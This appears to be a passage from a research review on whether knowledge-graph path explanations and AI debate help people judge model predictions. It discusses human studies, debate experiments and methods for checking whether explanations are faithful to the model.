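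Language models matched human ratings less well in studies outside the graph literature. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), people and language models rated the same explanations of a model's predictions, and their ratings differed significantly on satisfaction, completeness and usefulness. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three language models rate legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average of three human annotators. The models largely agreed with one another about which set-ups produced better reasoning, so agreement between model raters does not guarantee agreement with people.

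The human ratings in that comparison were also unreliable. Agreement among the three annotators on comprehensiveness was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect. No substitute can closely match people who disagree about what a good explanation is, so this disagreement probably accounts for some of the weak correlation.

Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, avoid asking for a rating. They have a language model play the user and measure whether an explanation helps it guess what a link-prediction model answered. The same researchers give the details in *GRainsaCK* (2025), a software library built around the method. Let $q$ be a question with a missing object, $a$ the link predictor's answer, $x$ the explanation and $S$ the language model's guess. The score is

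$$F = \mathbb{1}[S(q, x) = a] - \mathbb{1}[S(q, \varnothing) = a]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\varnothing$ means the language model gets no explanation. $F$ is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

*Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, lecture slides by d'Amato (2025), gives an example. A link predictor predicts that Nick Mason's record label is Capitol Records, and the explanation is that he belongs to Pink Floyd, whose label is Capitol. If the language model guesses another label without the explanation and Capitol with it, the explanation scores 1.

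The language model could have reached its answer by copying the last name in the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns more generally that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. GRainsaCK also prompts the language model for the object that makes the triple true, but scores it on whether its answer matches the link predictor's. If the link predictor is wrong, a language model that gives the right answer loses credit.

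Barile and colleagues report overall agreement between LP-DIXIT and user evaluations. GRainsaCK provides three datasets for such checks, but only FR200K, a graph of French royal families with six relations, has ratings from users. Those users rated how intuitive an explanation seemed, not whether it helped somebody guess an answer. If the agreement holds up, it's mild evidence that intuitiveness and helpfulness go together for simple family facts. In October 2025, d'Amato still listed a dedicated user study of the method as a next step.

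LP-DIXIT's comparison of explanation methods found that the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. Hildebrandt and colleagues similarly noticed that the first hop in R2D2 usually holds most of the relevant information. But LP-DIXIT's result is based on a language model's guesses, and a person may need a second fact that the model already has from training.

### A quiz with six facts per claim

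Hildebrandt and colleagues tested decisions with an online quiz in which people took the judge's role. Each of the ten rounds showed a statement about an unnamed celebrity and six facts from the two agents' paths, written out in English. Respondents decided whether the statement was true and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They saw the facts in random order, without being told which agent had supplied each one or how the judge had scored it. The instructions warned that some facts would be useless and added, "Guessing is part of this game!"

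The fourth statement was "Person 4 has nationality Austrian." Two of the six facts were about directing the film *From Here to Eternity*, and one of these added that Ernest Borgnine acted in it. Two more were about producing *A Man for All Seasons*, and these added that it is available on Netflix in the United Kingdom and that it is a British film. Another gave Person 4's birthplace as Vienna. The last was "Person 4 lived in Vienna. Arnold Schönberg also lived in Vienna." The statement is true, and the birthplace alone is almost enough to decide it. The film facts are nearly useless for this.

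Hildebrandt and colleagues invited 109 people, and 44 took part (45 according to the supplement). They answered 81.8% of the questions correctly. Five of the ten statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50%. The majority and R2D2's judge were each right on nine of the ten statements.

Most respondents and the judge wrongly rejected the statement that Margaret Thatcher was a Methodist. One of the six facts was that she belonged to the Church of England, but she had belonged to both churches at different times, so the statement was true. Respondents rejected it even though the instructions said that a person can have more than one religion.

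Respondents also had some idea of when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy was 89% when they said they were "rather certain" or "absolutely certain", and 68.4% otherwise. Since their overall accuracy was 81.8%, they must have felt certain about roughly 65% of their answers. This is useful because a user who can tell when the evidence is weak can look elsewhere.

### Does the judge share human intuition?

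Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude from the agreement on all ten statements that the paths are informative and that the judge is "aligned with human intuition". It is plausible that the paths are informative, since respondents did much better than guessing and knew nothing about the celebrities except the facts they saw. But the quiz is far from enough to show that the judge is aligned with human intuition.

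Ten statements are a very small sample. If the judge and the majority agreed on 74% of all statements of this kind, they would still agree on ten out of ten about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out only true agreement rates below about 74%.

The judge and the majority could also agree because both are usually right. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of statements, and on all ten statements about 14% of the time, even if they used different facts. Their shared mistake about Thatcher is better evidence that they read the paths in the same way, but it is only one statement.

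The majority answer of 44 people also overstates how often a single user would agree with the judge. The published figures imply that the average respondent agreed with the judge on between 82% and 92% of the statements. The exact number depends on how many people got the Thatcher question right, which must be between none and half. This is still high, but well short of perfect agreement.

Some facts settle the question almost by themselves. The first statement was that a person was female, and one of the facts was an Oscar nomination for Best Actress. The ninth made the same claim about a person whose facts included a Grammy nomination for Best Male Pop Vocal Performance. Anyone would get these right, so agreement on them is little evidence that the judge weighs subtler facts as people do.

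Random paths might also have included such facts. Award nominations turn up in the quiz so often that a random walk starting from a well-known actress may well hit one. The quiz had no version with random paths, so it is unclear how much of the 32-point advantage over guessing comes from the agents' training and how much from simply having six facts about the person.

The quiz also had no version without paths. This matters less when the celebrity is unnamed, since people without paths would have to guess, but a real user knows who the claim is about. Without any path, most people could reject the claim that Mandela was an actor, so the 81.8% doesn't show how much the paths would help them. Measuring that takes controlled studies of decisions with and without explanations.

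Hiding the names did not always conceal who the person was. Person 8 appeared in *Home Alone*, is a friend of Michael Jackson and had a nomination for Worst Actor, and many film fans would think of Macaulay Culkin. The researchers asked respondents not to look anything up, but people can't help recognising somebody. Asking respondents after each round whether they had guessed the person's identity would have let the researchers analyse those answers separately.

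The quiz was harder than a real application in one way, because the paths were not filtered, ranked by score or labelled with the agent that supplied them. Hildebrandt and colleagues left these steps out to keep the setting objective, but they point out that including them would have led to clearer results. They also called for a larger controlled experiment with other methods for comparison.

### How low ratings and good decisions can both be true

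A rater usually judges one path, while a respondent in the quiz had six. If each path independently had a 30% chance of containing a fact that settles the question, the chance that at least one of the six did would be $1 - 0.7^6$, or about 88%. In the Vienna example, a rater might reject all four paths about films, but the decision would still be easy.

The standards also differ. A path got full marks from Bai and colleagues only if it was sufficient to deduce the answer, but a path could be useful in the quiz just by making one answer more likely than the other. For example, living in Vienna doesn't prove that someone is Austrian, but it makes that more likely.

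BIMR and SQUIRE also rate only paths that lead to the right answer, so they leave out evidence that helps people reject a statement. In the quiz, the fact that Person 5 was a Catholic helped people reject the statement that Person 5 was a Calvinist. Neither set of ratings would include a path that ends at Catholicism, because it doesn't reach "Calvinism", the answer the model is supposed to find.

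The quiz questions were also easier. They covered gender, profession, nationality, ethnicity and religion, and award nominations and birthplaces are often informative about these. BIMR has 182 relations, including some, such as cause of death, for which sensible paths are rare.

Research on explanations in ordinary language suggests that the gap extends beyond these studies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked people to read a language model's explanation of one answer and predict its answers to related questions. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it supported these predictions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* compared human ratings with outcomes for 60 pieces of legal reasoning. The correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning seemed and whether it predicted the court's decision was 0.08, which is indistinguishable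 from zero. Neither study had people decide from paths, but both results make it risky to infer usefulness from ratings.

A correct decision doesn't show that people based it on the paths, either. Most respondents correctly said that the third statement in the quiz, that Person 3 has Jewish ethnicity, was true. None of the six facts was about ethnicity or religion. They included a relationship with Keira Knightley, time spent living in Queens and an award for *The Pianist*. Some respondents may have recognised Adrien Brody, and others may have guessed from the film's subject, the persecution of a Jewish musician. An annotator would probably have marked all of these paths unreasonable.

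## Whether explanations and debates improve human decisions

In R2D2's quiz, people decided from the paths alone, but someone using such a system would normally also have the model's answer and their own knowledge. To find out whether the paths add anything, researchers have to compare groups that differ only in what they receive.

### What a controlled test compares

A good test has at least three groups, all deciding the same cases:

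- *Alone*: people see only the case.
- *Answer only*: people also see the model's answer, ideally with its confidence.
- *Answer plus explanation*: people see the answer, the confidence and the explanation.

The gap between "alone" and "answer only" is the value of the model's advice, and the gap between "answer only" and "answer plus explanation" is the value of the explanation. Comparing "answer plus explanation" with "alone" combines the two effects. If people are right 60% of the time and the model 90%, anyone who copies the model's answers gains 30 points, which a researcher could wrongly attribute to the explanation.

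Average accuracy can also hide what an explanation does. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $r$ people's accuracy in those cases, and $w$ their accuracy when the model is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)\,w, \qquad \text{change} = q\,\Delta r + (1-q)\,\Delta w.$$

Suppose the model is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise $r$ by 2 points but lower $w$ by 10. The average changes by 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10, or about 0.1 points, so the explanations seem to have had no effect, even though people now accept many more of the model's mistakes. Researchers call this *over-reliance*, and a test can measure it only if it includes enough cases that the model gets wrong.

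A fourth group could get the model's answer with an irrelevant explanation, such as a random path. If this group also accepts more answers, people are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

### Clinicians judging drug predictions

The best evidence on graph paths comes from medicine. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a graph neural network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. Its knowledge graph has about 8 million links between drugs, diseases, proteins and other entities. A separate module scores how important each link is to a prediction, from 0 to 1, and displays the important links as paths between the drug and the disease.

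The researchers tested faithfulness by checking whether these links matter to the model. When they kept only links with a score above 0.5, about 15% of the graph, the model's area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. When they removed those links and kept the rest, the area fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the module finds links the model depends on. But 15% of this graph is over a million links, and a clinician reads only a handful of paths. The test doesn't establish that those few paths account for a prediction.

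Twelve people took part in the human study: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. They assessed 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were right. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 46% with explanations (p = 0.044) and confidence by 49%. The 46% is a relative increase, from 54% accuracy when participants saw only the model's score to 79% when they also saw paths. Participants also took about three times as long with paths, 58 seconds compared with 18.

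The comparison group saw the model's score, so the study isolates the value of the explanation. But no group worked without the model, so it can't show whether TxGNN improves experts' decisions.

The study also displayed the explanations as isolated entities and as a network diagram. Each participant judged four predictions per condition, which gave 48 judgments for each. Participants were right in 38 of the 48 with paths, 32 with the network diagram, and 26 with the score alone. Isolated entities did no better than the score alone. The same algorithm picked the content for all three displays, so laying out the evidence as a chain probably helped by itself.

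Three-quarters of the predictions were right, so a participant who agreed with every one would have scored about 36 out of 48. Most of the improvement from 26 to 38 could come from experts accepting more of the model's predictions. Only about 12 judgments per condition concerned wrong predictions, too few to tell whether paths helped people catch them. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that a larger one could include more kinds of expertise.

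Other research on graph explanations gives little evidence about whether they improve decisions. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two papers on helping people understand graph neural network explanations. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) had two life-science graduates rate ten path explanations from 1 to 5, alongside MINERVA's paths for the same hypotheses. The new system's paths did better overall in all ten cases, but ratings can't show whether the paths would improve anyone's decisions. In a case study for *HypoChainer* (2025), a tool that combines a language model with graph paths, two specialists looked for new uses of epilepsy drugs while one of the researchers guided the session. The study is useful for learning how experts work with paths, but it had no comparison group.

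### Explanations in human-AI teams

Much larger studies have been done outside knowledge graphs. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier work that reported benefits from explanations and found that in nearly every study, the AI alone was more accurate than the people who used it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. Explanations that persuade people to defer to the AI will look helpful in such a study, even though the AI alone would have been more accurate.

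They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and looked for *complementary performance*, where the team does better than either alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, leaving about 100 per condition after screening. The workers classified beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). For the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and its explanations highlighted influential words. The pay included a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it just by copying the AI.

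On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, the AI's answer also helped, and explanations added no measurable improvement.

When the AI was right, explaining its answer generally made people more accurate than showing only its confidence. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, which taught participants to rely on it less.

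The researchers also tried better explanations. For the reviews, one of them hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each side, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. For the LSAT questions, they condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote equally fluent arguments for the wrong ones, so a good argument was no sign that the answer was right. R2D2 has a similar problem because one of its agents has to argue for a falsehood in every debate.

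Participants still liked the better explanations. In one LSAT condition, they saw expert explanations, including one for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. In that group, 63% rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, though the two groups were about equally accurate. As with paths, people's ratings of an explanation can differ from its effect on their decisions.

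When the AI was unsure, participants who saw highlights for both its answer and the alternative agreed with it less often than participants who saw highlights for its answer only. This should reduce over-reliance, but it didn't raise overall accuracy, perhaps because people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves.

Other studies do report gains. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) finds that experts doing real job tasks perform better with an AI that gives explanations than with one that doesn't. It criticises much of the earlier literature for testing non-experts on unrealistic tasks, which is a fair criticism of studies where crowd workers judge beer reviews.

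The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and 4 found no significant change. But many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they got help, which doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. In one of the review's examples, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that came with explanations, but the AI's answers alone could account for the whole gain. Counting studies also gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one.

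*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a more informative experiment that varied whether the AI's recommendation was correct. Clinicians who got explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones than clinicians who got none. The review also cites studies in which clinicians relied too much on the AI, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

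*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a theory for these mixed results. An explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, whether or not it spells out the AI's reasoning. In most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to check, so explanations usually don't help. The beer reviews fit this theory. Highlighting "delicious" shows a reader that the review contains a positive word, but she still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the beer, which she could have done without the highlight.

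People must also be willing to check an explanation. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five studies, they found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easier to understand, and that people use them more when there is more to gain from good performance. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the original problem, most people have little reason to use it.

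### Debates with human judges

Experiments on debate often use a different comparison, *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers assign the adviser the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. If the split is even, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time. Consultancy therefore tests whether people can resist a one-sided argument, which is harder than using an AI that is usually right.

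*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) used questions about long texts and found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see and found that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the information gap, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly.

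Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For example, judges might have to decide whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, so their advantage was what they had learned in training.

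Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate condition, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. If 92 people chose between the two statements by flipping coins, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time, so it isn't clear that judges ended up better than chance. They also started well below chance, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing at random. The study had no group that answered twice with no debate or consultancy in between, and the consultancy group can't fully replace one because it started near 50%.

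Judges' confidence was more informative. Among people who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% of them who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right.

When Carro and colleagues had language models judge the debates without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The same arguments can help one reader and mislead another, which is a reason not to use a trained judge's accuracy as a stand-in for a person's.

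In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate led to higher accuracy and fewer harmful changes of mind than consultancy, and its advantage was largest for people with mainstream views. When an adviser argued against these people's initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. When the adviser agreed with them, it fell only from 61.3% to 59.5%.

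### Why the results differ

The table collects the main comparisons of people's decisions.

| Study | Readers and task | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 12 medical experts judging drug predictions | Model's score → score and paths | 54% → 79% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Crowd workers classifying beer reviews, about 100 per group | Alone → AI's answer and confidence | 82% → 89% |
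| Bansal and colleagues | Same task | AI's answer and confidence → the same with highlighted words | 89% → 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts judging claims about technology | Before → after a debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Same task | Before → after a single adviser | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People judging COVID-19 claims | Before → after an adviser who disagreed with them | 62.8% → 58.7% |

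Only the rows for drug predictions and highlighted words isolate the effect of an explanation. Their results differ partly because the explanations gave readers different amounts of new information. The highlighted words were already in the review, while a path from a drug through a protein to a disease may contain a fact that a physician didn't know or had never connected with this disease.

New information probably also explains why debates help more when the judge can't see the source text. A debater can quote the text, and a program can confirm that the quotation is genuine, which gives the judge a fact she lacked. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, she gets only assertions. If one debater claims there was a commercial market and the other denies it, she has to go by which account seems more coherent.

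However, hiding the text also makes the gains look bigger. Without the text, the judge is close to guessing, so almost any relevant evidence helps. Hiding the celebrities' names in R2D2's quiz had the same effect. An editor who already knows who Mandela is has less to gain from a path about him.

Time also matters. Parrish and colleagues' judges worked under a time limit, and experts who saw TxGNN's paths spent 40 seconds longer on each prediction than those who saw only a score. That extra time is negligible for someone choosing drugs for a clinical trial, but it adds up to 11 hours for someone checking 1,000 triples, who may do better to spend those hours looking up the doubtful ones.

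### What to expect when the key premise is hidden

The Campbell path leaves out the premises that would make it an argument, so a user who confirms both hops still can't check the judge's answer. Under Fok's theory, the path should therefore add little to that answer. Its effect may be negative for some readers.

A reader who finds the path absurd may trust the judge less. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of claims, and absurd paths make people reject 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers. Their accuracy then changes by 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6 points, because most of the extra rejections are of right answers.

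A reader who doesn't notice the gap may trust the judge too much. If a chef whom the graph wrongly lists as an actor takes Campbell's place, the reader can check both hops, find them true and become more confident in a wrong answer. This is a realistic worry because people in the LSAT study accepted more wrong answers when a fluent argument came with them.

A specialist may be able to supply the missing premise herself. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition that affects brain development, was zolpidem, a sedative. Its explanation is a path through *GABRG2*, a gene linked to the receptors on which zolpidem acts. A physician might well reject the suggestion, since sedating an underdeveloped brain seems like a bad idea. Huang and colleagues found in the medical literature that zolpidem can temporarily wake underactive neurons in some patients with brain injuries,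 though part of the evidence is anecdotal. A physician who doesn't know this has little reason to accept the path.

The TxGNN study tested only people with medical training, so general readers would probably get less than its 25-point gain from paths like these. Even among the experts, five said that more information about the entities and links would help them assess the explanations.

A debate could expose a hidden premise, because an opponent who can reply would ask what Campbell has to do with acting, and the other side would have to answer. R2D2's agents don't respond to each other, so the gains from multi-round debates may not carry over. Its opposing paths could still make users less likely to accept the judge's answer automatically, as highlights for both sides did in the review study.

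A direct test would need four groups. The first would see only the judge's answer, the second the answer and the path, and the third the answer and the path with "Campbell is an actor" printed underneath. The fourth would see an unrelated true fact about Campbell in place of that premise, to check whether any gain comes just from having more to read. Some claims should involve people whose profession the graph has wrong, like the chef. If people fail to check the path because a premise is hidden, printing the premise should help most with these claims and with readers who don't know who Campbell is, while the unrelated fact should make no difference.

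## Repairing a path for its reader with rules, missing facts and plain language

One way to repair the path is to print "Campbell is an actor" under it. An engineer could also train the agents to find paths that need no extra premise, rearrange or reword the paths they already find, or let the user change the evidence and rerun the judge. Few researchers have tested such repairs on people. A repair can also produce an argument that satisfies the reader but has little to do with the judge's decision.

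### Rewarding paths that follow a rule

The graph contained a better argument for Mandela being an actor than the one the agent gave:

> Mandela has a friend, Naomi Campbell. Campbell is an actor.

This is still weak, and the claim is still false, but a reader can see how the argument should work. It follows a rule that a mining program could find in the graph:

$$\text{profession}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{friend}(X,A) \wedge \text{profession}(A,Y)$$

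Suppose the graph has 2,000 cases in which a person's friend has some profession, and the person shares that profession in 300 of them. The rule that friends share a profession then has a confidence of 0.15. Displaying this number next to the path gives the reader the missing premise that friends tend to share a profession. The reader would also need to know how common actors are in the graph, since 15% is unimpressive if 20% of the people in it are actors.

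RuleGuider steers its agent towards such paths by rewarding it for following mined rules. R2D2's supporting agent could get a similar reward,

$$R = t + \lambda c,$$

where $t$ is the judge's score for the path, $c$ is the confidence of the rule it follows (0 if there is none) and $\lambda$ sets how much rules matter. Suppose the judge gives 1.2 to the path that ends at DiCaprio and 0.9 to the one that ends at "Actor". With $\lambda = 0$, the agent learns to prefer DiCaprio. With $\lambda = 3$, the path to "Actor" earns 0.9 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.35 and wins. A matching reward for the opposing agent is harder to define, because mined rules conclude that a fact holds and never that it doesn't.

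This repair keeps the explanation tied to the decision because the judge still scores the path that the reader sees. But the judge receives a vector for Campbell as well as her name, so some of its information is still hidden from the reader.

Human ratings suggest a modest gain, since RuleGuider scored only slightly higher than MultiHop on the benchmark from Lv and colleagues. A rule's confidence is also a poor guide to whether people find it reasonable. A sample of 500 rules with an AnyBURL confidence of at least 0.01 had an average human rating of 0.216, where 1 means reasonable. Even the rule that puts a producer's spouse in the cast met that threshold.

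*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* uses a reward that targets explanatory quality more directly, but its only evidence from people is again ratings.

### Finding missing facts by deletion and retraining

If the agent keeps its path through DiCaprio, a program must work out which unstated facts to print. The most direct method is to delete a fact from the graph, retrain the model and check whether its prediction gets weaker. Doing this for each of the 272,115 training triples in FB15k-237 would take far too long, so explainers first estimate which facts matter and retrain only to check the estimate.

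Sun, Shi and Tong (2024), in *eXpath*, do this for models that predict links from embeddings. One of their examples is the prediction that the animated film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. The method has four steps:

1. The program collects every path of up to three hops from the film to Japan and keeps only the sequence of relations. One sequence says that the film shares a language with something whose country is Japan.
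2. For each sequence, it makes a copy of the film without any facts of the sequence's first relation, in this case language, and trains an embedding for the copy. The sequence's relevance is $1 - f(\text{copy}, \text{Japan})/f(\text{film}, \text{Japan})$, where $f$ is the model's score. If the score falls from 10 to 6, the relevance is 0.4. The program repeats this at the Japan end and drops the sequence unless both values are positive.
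3. It treats the remaining sequences as rules and counts how often they hold in the graph. It also considers simpler rules, such as "a film in Japanese comes from Japan". A rule needs a confidence of at least 0.1 and has to cover at least 1% of the known facts of the kind it predicts. The program then multiplies the confidence by $n/(n+10)$, where $n$ is the number of cases that support the rule, so a rule with only five cases keeps a third of its confidence.
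4. It scores each fact by combining the rules that use it, and selects up to four facts with the highest scores.

The score in the last step is

$$CD(\text{fact}) = 1 - \prod_{\phi}\big(1 - \text{conf}(\phi)\, w(\phi)\big).$$

The product runs over the rules $\phi$ that use the fact, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for the fact's importance within the rule. For *Porco Rosso*, the top fact was that the film's language is Japanese. Four rules use it, with confidences of 0.669, 0.311, 0.194 and 0.122 before the reduction for small samples. Even with every weight at 1, they combine to 1 − 0.331 × 0.689 × 0.806 × 0.878, or about 0.84. Sun and colleagues report a value above 0.9, but their formula can't produce that from these four rules.

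The retraining test is more informative than this score. It uses the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on. After Sun and colleagues deleted the language fact and retrained the model, the reciprocal rank for this prediction fell by 73%. Deleting all four selected facts lowered it by 84%.

KGEAttack, an earlier method, chose the fact that the film is anime, supported by the rule that anime films come from Japan. The rule's confidence was 0.846, higher than any of the four above, and most readers would probably find it the best reason. But removing this fact didn't change the reciprocal rank. Showing "*Porco Rosso* is anime" under the prediction would therefore give users a plausible reason, but the model's prediction apparently didn't depend on it.

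"Apparently" is necessary for two reasons. The graph in this test, FB15k, often stores a fact in both directions, so the film's genre may have survived in a reversed triple. In another example, Sun and colleagues deleted the link that listed one film as the sequel of another, but the graph still listed the second film as the prequel of the first. The graph may also contain two good pieces of evidence for the same answer, in which case deleting either one changes little. The absence of a drop is therefore only weak evidence that a fact didn't matter, though a large drop is good evidence that it did.

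Across four graphs and three models, with 100 predictions each, deleting eXpath's four facts lowered the reciprocal rank by 66% on average, compared with 59% for Kelpie, an older method. The effect was much smaller on FB15k-237, the graph behind the Mandela path. With TransE embeddings, deleting four facts lowered the reciprocal rank by only 26%, and deleting eight lowered it by 33%. Predictions on this dense graph seem to rest on many facts, so a short list of missing premises would leave out much of what the model relied on. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their explanations help people.

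### Nudging the embeddings instead

Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, avoid retraining. They take the embeddings of the claim's subject and object and make 1,000 slightly different copies by adding random noise. For each copy, they record the model's score for the claim and its scores for nearby paths. If a path's score tends to rise and fall with the claim's, it probably reflects information that the model uses for the claim. They then fit a regression,

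$$\min_{\beta_j \ge 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^{1000}\Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

Here $y_i$ is the claim's score in copy $i$, $x_{ij}$ is the score of path $j$, and $\beta_j$ is that path's weight. The last term pushes most weights to zero, and the paths with positive weights form the explanation.

One claim was that Leopold Mozart is a parent of Maria Mozart. The top path was that Maria is a child of Leopold, with a weight of 0.983. This is faithful but useless to anybody who doubts the claim, because it only restates it. With that fact excluded, the explanation became:

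| Weight | Path |
|---|---|
| 0.550 | Maria has a parent, Anna, whose spouse is Leopold |
| 0.329 | Leopold has a child, Wolfgang |
| 0.312 | Maria has a parent, Anna |
| 0.300 | Leopold has a spouse, Anna, whose child is Maria |
| 0.061 | Leopold's ethnicity is Bavarian |

A person would say most of this. Kumar-Singh and colleagues checked how well the weights describe the model by measuring how much of the variation in the claim's score the regression predicts. It predicted about 70% for the Mozart claim, but only 29% on average for true facts. The method mostly returned no paths for false claims, averaging 0.2 compared with 1.9 for true ones. This is a serious gap for a debate system, where someone argues for a false claim about half the time.

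LinkLogic can also include a false link in an explanation. To explain why Edith Frank is a parent of Anne Frank, it used the link "Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank", though Margot was Anne's sister. The training graph had no sibling relation, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues suspect that the model substituted "spouse", which also runs both ways. They found ten such cases. After they added a sibling relation and retrained the model, it classified six of the ten pairs as siblings.

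Changing "spouse" to "sister" in the printed explanation would make it true and much more convincing, but it would also hide the model's error, which a user checking the model should know about. Kumar-Singh and colleagues tested their explanations against a common-sense benchmark of family relationships rather than with human readers, so it is unclear how a reader would react to either version.

### Keeping only a small piece of the graph

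RAW-Explainer, by Kubo and colleagues, is designed for path-reasoning graph neural networks. It takes the opposite approach to deletion, searching for a small connected piece of the graph from which a model can still find the right answer.

A network trained on a whole graph may fail on a fragment simply because it was never trained on one so small. To reduce this problem, Kubo and colleagues train a separate evaluator on graphs with missing links, removing more of the links that are further from the entities in the question. They then freeze the evaluator while the explainer learns which links to keep. Otherwise the evaluator could learn to rely on links that the explainer marks as unimportant. EVAL-X uses a similar precaution.

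However, Kubo and colleagues train the explainer to preserve the true answer rather than the model's answer, so when the model is wrong, the explanation supports an answer it didn't give. For Mandela's profession, the method would look for links that lead to "lawyer", and the user wouldn't learn why a judge had accepted "actor".

### A premise that helps the reader but not the judge

With the missing facts filled in, the Mandela argument reads:

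> Mandela has a friend, Naomi Campbell, who is an actor. Campbell has dated Leonardo DiCaprio, who is also an actor.

Both added premises are in the graph, and with them the argument makes some sense. That doesn't show that the judge used them. R2D2's judge scores only the two original hops, so printing the added premises has no effect on its answer.

Suppose two judges each give the claim a score of 0.80 after receiving the Campbell path. The first judge's vector for Campbell encodes that she acts. When an engineer replaces it with the vector of an accountant who has about as many links, its score falls to 0.30. The second judge has learned that the graph records who dated whom mostly for entertainers, so it treats any path containing "dated" as evidence for "actor". The same replacement lowers its score only to 0.79.

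The repaired argument is equally plausible with either judge, but it accurately describes only the first. With the second, it misleads the user into thinking that the judge used the professions of Mandela's friends. If the claim were about a politician whose friend had dated a banker, she would expect the judge to reject "actor", but the judge would accept it.

A system could avoid misleading her by labelling each premise with how it was found. "The graph also lists Campbell as an actor" is true for both judges, but the system should say "The judge relied on Campbell being an actor" only after a test like the vector swap.

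### Sorting and merging the paths

Some repairs leave the evidence alone and only change its layout. The simplest are the steps that Hildebrandt and colleagues left out of their quiz: filtering the paths, ranking them by score and grouping them by agent. These are cheap because the judge already scores every path separately. The Mandela debate could appear as:

> For: Mandela has a friend, Naomi Campbell, who has dated Leonardo DiCaprio.
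> Against: Mandela is a lawyer, and a barrister is a kind of lawyer.

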